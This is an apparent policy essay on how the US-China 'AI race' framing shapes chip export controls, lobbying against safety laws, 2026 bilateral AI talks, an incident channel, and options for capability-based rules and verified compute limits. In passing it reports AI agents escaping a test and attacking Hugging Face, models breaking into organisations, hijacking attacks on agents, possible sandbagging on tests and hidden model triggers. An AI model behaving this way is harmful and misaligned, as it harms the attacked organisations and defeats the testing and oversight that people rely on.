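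It is also unclear whether the emphasis on adoption has worked. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that surveys comparing AI adoption in the two countries give contradictory results, depending on their respondents and measures of adoption.

Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. Transformer lists the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba among those who have said so. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in a September 2025 speech that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the eventual goal. Wu sells cloud computing, so he has a commercial reason to talk like this, as his American competitors do, but Alibaba also builds some of China's best models.

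Transformer discounts these ambitions mainly for lack of money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computing, think AGI will need a body to act in the world. But DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight months later with perhaps a seventh of the computation, so a company with a smaller budget may still be trying to build AGI, and may succeed.

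Chinese developers could be racing to AGI even if Beijing is not, just as American companies were trying to build it before their government took much interest. People who fear losing control of AI have most reason to watch the developers, while those who fear authoritarian lock-in have more reason to watch the government, which could take over a successful company's work.

### Who "China" is

Oly Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had written in its newsletter that China was trying to preserve its access to chips by smuggling them, buying versions just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. Sourbut asked who this "China" was. Smugglers, technology companies and government ministries had done these things separately and for their own reasons. Nvidia, an American company, had helped by designing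 chips to fit under the limit. Sourbut pointed out that companies compete hardest with others in the same market, so Google cares more about Microsoft's supply of chips than about Alibaba's.

He worried that writers who treat each country as a single player make conflict more likely, because readers stop noticing the people and organisations that might prefer to cooperate.

An EA Forum commenter broadly agreed with Sourbut but thought he had underestimated governments' influence. American military and space programmes bought many of the first semiconductors, and Taiwan's government provided half the money to start TSMC, now the most important maker of advanced chips. Another commenter said that when most people call Google an American asset, they mean that it pays taxes and hires people in the United States, obeys American regulators and would probably help the country in a war. Sourbut accepted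 that governments had influence, but described them as mostly passive, intervening only through broad economic measures.

That description is out of date. By late 2026 the Pentagon had used Claude to find targets, and Beijing was drafting a licensing system for exports of the most capable Chinese models. But the same events support his main point. Treating AI as a contest between two countries doesn't account for an American government that tries to ruin an American developer, or for Chinese companies that want the Nvidia chips their own government discourages them from buying.

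### How companies have used the argument

Transformer's investigation traces how American technology companies have invoked China since 2017. That year, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

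The argument later became a standard reply to safety laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the Chinese threat while the group's chief executive argued against separate state laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its advice to the federal government on the AI Action Plan. It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright rules on training data.

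These cases show that companies found the argument useful, but not that it decided the outcome. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but his published reasons were mainly about its focus on the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed the law that now applies to frontier developers in California, and New York passed its own. The argument has had more success in Washington. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, then recommends removing federal regulations and discouraging state ones.

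Officials have also used the frame to justify opposite policies on chips, so it gives them little help in choosing between the two. Officials under Joe Biden feared that whoever reached AGI first would have a lasting advantage, so they tried to keep advanced chips out of China. David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and thought it better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than to have a reason to make their own. Anthropic favours restrictions and Nvidia opposes them. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the developers who would buy them.

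Transformer has its own conflict of interest, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for work at CSET and the RAND Corporation, which the article names among the research groups that influenced Biden's policy. The article still criticizes that policy's assumptions. A reader might more reasonably suspect it of being too hard on opponents of safety laws, because one of the funder's aims is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

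### What officials said in 2026

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at an event in Washington to call for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials and falling for propaganda. Scott Bessent, who was about to lead the American side in talks with China, wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

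By November Trump was defending both cooperation and competition. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China at a White House press conference and then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He had told Fox News that he would accept reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the summit in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. These statements suggest that he might accept a rule that costs little, but would probably reject one that made American developers wait several months.

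Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, most of them Chinese, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But some of the most serious incidents on record involved American models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and the Chinese hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 were using Claude. Chinese models have been used in attacks too, including the break-ins at South Korean banks, so his concern about them is reasonable.

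The frame also affects debate in China. Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the American Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant complained there that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life harder for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is one person's remark, but it fits the way Chinese state media now present American calls for restraint. In the formal models of races, risk also rises with each side's enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. Politicians who describe second place as ruin may be increasing that enmity.

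### The missile gap

Lovely compares talk of an AI race with China to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In August 1958, an American National Intelligence Estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready for use in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the United States was falling behind. After American satellites began photographing Soviet territory, a new estimate in September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers that could reach the United States at 10 to 25. Lovely puts the true number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had dozens.

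The 1958 estimate was mostly about what Soviet industry could produce if the government gave missiles enough priority, but politicians treated it as a forecast of actual production. Some Americans similarly infer from China's engineers, power stations and factories that China plans to build AGI first.

The mistake had lasting effects. Kennedy's government continued to expand its missile forces after it knew there was no gap, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own forces and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. Historians disagree about how much this was a response to the American build-up, since Soviet leaders had other reasons for it, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

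The analogy fails in several ways. The missile gap was a claim that America was behind, whereas Trump and Bessent say it is ahead in AI, and test results support this. The closest modern equivalent is the claim by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, that the United States faced a "compute gap". Chinese AI is also much easier to inspect than Soviet missiles were, because anyone can download and test many of the models. And the models are good. DeepSeek previewed R1 the day after the commission published its report, and the best Chinese models have remained within months of the American ones, so it would have been wrong to dismiss Chinese AI in 2024 because of the missile gap.

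The comparison is more useful for judging claims about China's intentions, which no public benchmark measures. It also shows that direct evidence can correct an exaggerated threat. Sceptics had doubted the missile estimates for years, but the photographs showed that they were too high.

### What the frame has achieved

People who defend the rivalry frame can point to the export controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Transformer links the controls to the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition, and to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. If Chris McGuire is right that the controls produced the American lead, they are the frame's most important result. Even people who want a slowdown would benefit, because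 any extra time for safety work depends on that lead.

Fear of China has also made officials take security more seriously. A company may accept some risk that spies will steal its model, but the theft would harm the whole country. A government is also more likely to act on a threat from a foreign rival than on a general warning about misaligned AI. Sacks describes an open secret in Washington: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." This works for supporters of safety as well as for lobbyists. Better protection of model weights, for example, helps against both Chinese spies and criminals.

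The differences between the two governments are real, despite lobbyists' exaggerations. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demands and sue, but a Chinese developer could not safely do the same to the PLA. China would also keep competing if Americans stopped talking about a race. At the September summit, Xi Jinping said the two countries should keep catching up with each other instead of wrestling until one of them loses, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). He described the competition generously while also asking for looser restrictions on advanced chips.

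These points justify keeping the most advanced chips from the Chinese military and protecting American models from theft. They are much weaker reasons to oppose safety laws. Scott Alexander's estimate that testing rules would delay American developers by a few days may be too low, but nobody has shown that such rules would make them lose their lead.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing found this remarkable given the growing number of incidents involving frontier AI. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) argues that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete.

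Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In the weeks before the talks, officials met at conferences of the G20 group of large economies. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke to China's science minister, and that both countries signed a set of principles for emerging technologies. Treasury Secretary Bessent then held talks on trade and AI just before the Washington summit and called them "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

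The summit ended on 25 September without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House published a statement on the results that evening, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. The table adds what officials have said since.

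| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Testing | Bessent expects to exchange best practices for tests before release | Xi wants both countries to prevent AI security risks together |
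| Human control | Humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent | AI should remain under human control, according to Xinhua |

The US and Chinese governments have not settled on a name for the subject. According to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026), the White House said that both governments had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter if they had to decide which systems a rule covered, though it hardly matters for a discussion of general risks.

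The testing row comes from a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems but warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions, and three days after that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they reached the unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Trump's "joint guardrails" may refer only to that understanding, since he did not explain them in detail. In early December The Free Press Journal still described the dialogue's status as unclear. The two presidents were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year later that month, at the G20 summit in Miami.

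So far the US and China have each promised to talk and to be reachable, but neither has promised to limit anything, allow inspections by the other or report every incident. Their public statements do not define an incident.

Even so, the channel could be valuable. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a US government attack, particularly during a crisis over Taiwan. OpenAI needed several days to discover that its own agents were responsible for the July attack. With a working channel, Washington could at least say early on that it had not ordered the attack and was looking for the source. Beijing would find it easier to judge whether that was true if the two sides had already dealt with smaller incidents this way.

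Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on lessons from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when they happen regularly, have a narrow scope and give each side something useful. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. If an AI channel were cut off in the same way, the two governments would be without it when they most needed it.

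A shortage of staff may be a bigger problem than a lack of trust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up on decisions. The United States has CAISI, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so Chinese testers may reasonably hesitate to share their findings with it.

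Bessent says human control of weapons has "nothing to do with competition". The Cold War partly supports him, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis and during an arms race. Rivals can agree on measures that prevent accidents without changing who is ahead. They find it much harder to agree to slow down, because a leader who measures success by the lead will see almost any such limit as a loss.

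### Rules based on what a model can do

One alternative is to regulate AI systems by their abilities and weaknesses, regardless of where they come from. For example, a government could require companies to screen the users of any model that can build working exploits. It could also refuse to buy any agent that fails a hijacking test.

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was easy to hijack, while GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public attacks that CAISI tried. A ban on Chinese models would exclude both, but a security standard based on those attacks would admit GLM-5.2 and exclude R1-0528, along with any American model that failed. Unlike a ban, the standard would leave Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, with a commercial reason to keep improving its security.

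Such rules can miss capable models if they are based on training compute. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. By Epoch's estimates, both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 fall below that threshold. The law treats American and Chinese developers alike on paper, but a developer that can reach the same ability with less compute can stay below the threshold, and Chinese developers have had the most reason to learn to do this. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 and applies to any company that offers its model in Europe. A rule based on test results would not depend on compute, but a developer might train its model to do badly on the test.

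Tests also cannot reveal every risk to a buyer. A model could contain a hidden instruction that no tester thinks to trigger, and Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work regardless of how their models behave. These are good reasons to keep a Chinese supplier out of a military network or an intelligence agency, just as a Chinese ministry has good reasons to reject an American one. They are much weaker reasons to stop a shop from running a Chinese model on its own computers to answer questions about deliveries.

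The biggest limitation is that one country's rules do not bind developers elsewhere. If a Chinese company published the weights of a dangerous model, American law could punish businesses that used it, but criminals could still download it. China would need to have and enforce a similar rule to prevent the release.

### Reciprocal limits and verification

Each country could also accept limits on the condition that the other does too. Many supporters of a pause have this in mind, and it addresses the objection that China would carry on alone. The difficulty is checking that both sides comply.

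The end of the missile gap is an encouraging precedent. The satellites that corrected the American estimates later made it possible to check arms treaties, so neither government had to take the other's word for how many launchers it had built. These treaties included the first agreement to limit strategic missiles, in 1972.

AI development is harder to monitor from space. Suppose both countries agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 calculations. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in training, so a secret run at that limit would occupy about 8,000 chips for a year. With cooling, they would need around 10 megawatts. Brookings describes American data centres approaching a gigawatt, a hundred times as much. A satellite can find a site of that size, but a 10-megawatt site looks like any of thousands of ordinary data centres. Inspectors would therefore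 have to track the chips themselves, from the factory onwards, and check what the declared ones were doing. Better training methods would allow equally capable models to be trained with fewer chips, so any fixed limit would become less meaningful every year.

Combining this approach with export controls can be called "contain and verify", after the title of a LessWrong post. The United States would continue to restrict China's supply of chips, so fairly few would need to be tracked. It would offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections and limits that also applied to American companies. China would gain compute and some protection against an American breakthrough, and the United States would learn what Chinese developers were doing while it still had something to trade.

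The two halves of such a policy can work against each other. Containment gives China a reason to make its own chips, as its refusal of the H200 shows. Foreign inspectors would find Huawei's output much harder to track than Nvidia's exports. Containment also makes China suspicious of the tools that verification needs. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained ways to track them or shut them down remotely. Nvidia said they did not. China might accept a chip that reports its location if both countries had designed it and had to use it, but is unlikely to accept one that the United States requires only for exports. For the same reason, American companies would have to open their data centres to Chinese or neutral inspectors, which no American official has publicly offered.

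Smaller agreements would be easier to check. The two governments could exchange the results of tests on released open-weight models, which either can download and test. They could also agree to warn each other before publishing the weights of a model that passes a specified cyber test. Neither measure requires access to the other's data centres, and if one government failed to give a warning, the other would know as soon as the weights were published.
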